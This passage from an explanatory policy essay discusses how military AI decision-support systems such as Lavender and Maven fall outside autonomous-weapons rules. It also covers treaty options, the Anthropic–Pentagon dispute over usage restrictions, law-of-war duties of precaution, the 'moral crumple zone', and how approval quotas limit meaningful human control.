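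Supporters could negotiate outside the convention, where no single state could block them. The Red Cross cites a UN resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations. The convention has only 128 parties, so at least 35 of those states are outside it. States negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty outside the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. An agreement on autonomous weapons without those three might still influence what other armies buy, but it wouldn't bind the countries with the most advanced programmes.

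### Software that only advises

Even the treaty that campaigners want would probably have little effect on Lavender or Maven. If a person has to approve the strike, the software falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, however little the person does.

This gives armies a reason to add a human whose role is only nominal. A system that finds, ranks and strikes targets by itself needs two senior reviews. Its makers could add a button for an officer to press every 20 seconds. If the Pentagon accepts the result as a decision-support system, it no longer needs the reviews required for autonomous weapons, although the software still selects the same targets.

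CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the directive's definition to cover the software that directs weapons as well as the drone or missile that explodes. The new definition would include "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would close a loophole, because software at headquarters could command a hundred simple drones that are not individually autonomous. But it wouldn't cover software whose recommendations a person approves, because a person still intervenes. The paper also says that any agent whose actions can lead to a kill would fall within the directive's scope, which is much broader than its proposed definition.

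In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions. Even with a clearer definition of autonomous weapons, AI that only advises people would need a separate rule. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would put that rule in the same directive as the definitions. They want the Pentagon to name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. They would also require operators to review each machine-generated target carefully at every stage, and lawyers to review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they would a new missile.

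Almost all military software influences the use of force somehow. A weather program affects which aircraft fly, but no government will put every forecast through a weapons review. A workable rule might be to review only software that proposes a particular person, object or place for attack. This would cover Lavender, the Gospel and some uses of Maven, and exclude the weather program. It would also exclude a program used only to choose where to send surveillance drones, even though that choice affects whom an army finds and kills.

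### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also set limits through its terms of use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its bans on the Pentagon using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, blacklisted the company. By 1 October a US appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to the defence news site C4ISRNET.

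The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies whose repeated "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects these policies to become contract terms.

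The government has a strong argument about authority. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a tool will still work in the middle of a battle. The company's best argument is that its engineers may know that a model is too unreliable to choose targets alone. These arguments are compatible, because the company could be required to state the conditions in which its model has proved reliable, and the government could then take responsibility for using the model outside them.

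Neither side's position in the dispute would have had much effect on the use of AI to advise people. Anthropic's restriction concerned weapons that act without a person, and its model was reportedly already part of Maven, where people approve the strikes.

### Who takes the blame

Under the law of war, responsibility begins before anyone fires. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, to choose means that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were wrong. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

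The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo apply these duties to decision-support systems. The people who plan and approve strikes still have a duty to take precautions when software has prepared the strike, though the software can make this harder. An officer can't defend herself just by saying that the program recommended the target, and she can't verify the target by rereading the program's conclusion.

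What is feasible depends on how much time the situation allows. An army can usually compare the file on a fixed building with a recent image, and a commander's wish for a fast opening attack doesn't change that. The duty also covers people who plan attacks, so a general who orders 1,000 approvals in a day has made a legally relevant choice, even if he never sees a target file.

Criminal punishment is much less likely than this suggests. A conviction for attacking civilians normally requires intent, though some judges have accepted recklessness. A prosecutor would struggle to convict an officer of a war crime for honestly mistaking a school for a naval building. The programmer and the person who last updated the database are even less likely to have had criminal intent. The state remains responsible for what its forces do, whoever was at fault, so the UN mission on Minab could make findings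 against the United States without identifying a guilty officer. But no court can easily force a powerful state to pay or to change its procedures.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger, which she calls the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. In one of her cases, the crash of Air France Flight 447, public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unpractised and confused.

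An officer who approves machine-generated targets seems an ideal example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. Her name is on the approval, but other people set the threshold that hid a better target from her. Military practice often departs from Elish's pattern, though. After the Kabul drone strike of August 2021, the Pentagon decided to punish nobody. Whether the officer takes the blame or nobody does, the people who built the process have little reason to fix it.

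The blame an officer expects also affects what she decides. In an invented example, an officer thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the software has wrongly identified a target as a launcher. If she approves a mistaken strike, she shares the blame with the software, and she counts the damage to her career as 1. If she refuses and a real launcher then kills soldiers, she takes the blame alone, and she counts the damage as 4. The expected damage is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 if she approves and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 if she refuses, so an officer who puts her career first approves a strike that she believes is probably a mistake.

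Harsher punishment for wrong approvals would change her choice if she counted the damage from one as more than about 1.7 (1.2 / 0.7). It could also make her refuse sound strikes or avoid putting her name on anything. Protecting officers who refuse for a stated reason would instead reduce the damage she expects from refusing. If she counted the damage from a refusal as 2 instead of 4, the expected damage would be 0.6, low enough for her to act on what she believed.

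### Time, information and authority

The commitments require very different things of an officer reviewing a target file. The table applies four of the standards to a strike on a building, or on a vehicle that isn't expected to move soon.

| Standard | Time she needs | Information she needs | Authority she needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human being is "involved" | Seconds, or none if someone else launched the operation | None specified | None specified |
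| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Whatever the Pentagon considers appropriate | Enough to judge whether this system suits this task | To use the weapon or hold it back |
| Meaningful human control | Enough to examine the evidence and change her mind | The evidence behind the label, and where this version of the software tends to fail | To refuse, and to stop the strike while that is possible |
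| "Everything feasible" to verify | As long as waiting does little military harm | Recent sources that the army could reasonably consult | To delay the strike or send the file back |

Suppose she takes 3 minutes to read a file, 6 to compare it with a recent image, and 5 to weigh the expected civilian harm with a lawyer. For one target in four she also needs a ten-minute call to the analyst, which adds 2.5 minutes on average. Each target then takes an average of 16.5 minutes, so she can deal with 36 in a ten-hour shift without breaks. These figures are also invented, but an army could measure its own.

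With 36 targets she could meet all four standards, provided the images are recent and her commander accepts refusals. If her commander wants 200 approvals in the shift, she has 3 minutes for each, just enough to read the file. A human would still be involved, and the Pentagon could call her judgment appropriate, but she would have no meaningful control, and for fixed targets she would probably fall short of feasible precautions. Her training and character would make little difference, because the commander who set the quota has already decided how much checking she can do.

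The officer also doesn't fully control what information she receives. The June memorandum forbids companies to make material changes to a model without the government's knowledge and approval, but a procurement office can know about an update without anyone telling her.

An air defence supervisor with ten seconds to act can't examine the evidence, whatever the directive requires, and nobody can give them more time. Any meaningful control has to come earlier, when a commander decides where to place the battery, which parts of the sky to exclude and when to switch on the automatic mode. If the battery then shoots down a friendly aircraft on a crowded route, that commander had more control over the outcome than the supervisor who failed to press a button.

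This complicates the proposal to name one accountable person for each engagement. Naming someone makes it harder for an army to claim afterwards that nobody was in charge. But if the person named is always the officer who gave the last approval, the army will have created Elish's crumple zone on purpose. The record should also name whoever set the confidence threshold, the daily quota and the maximum age of the data. An investigator could then ask the general why he allowed three minutes per target before asking the officer how she used that time.
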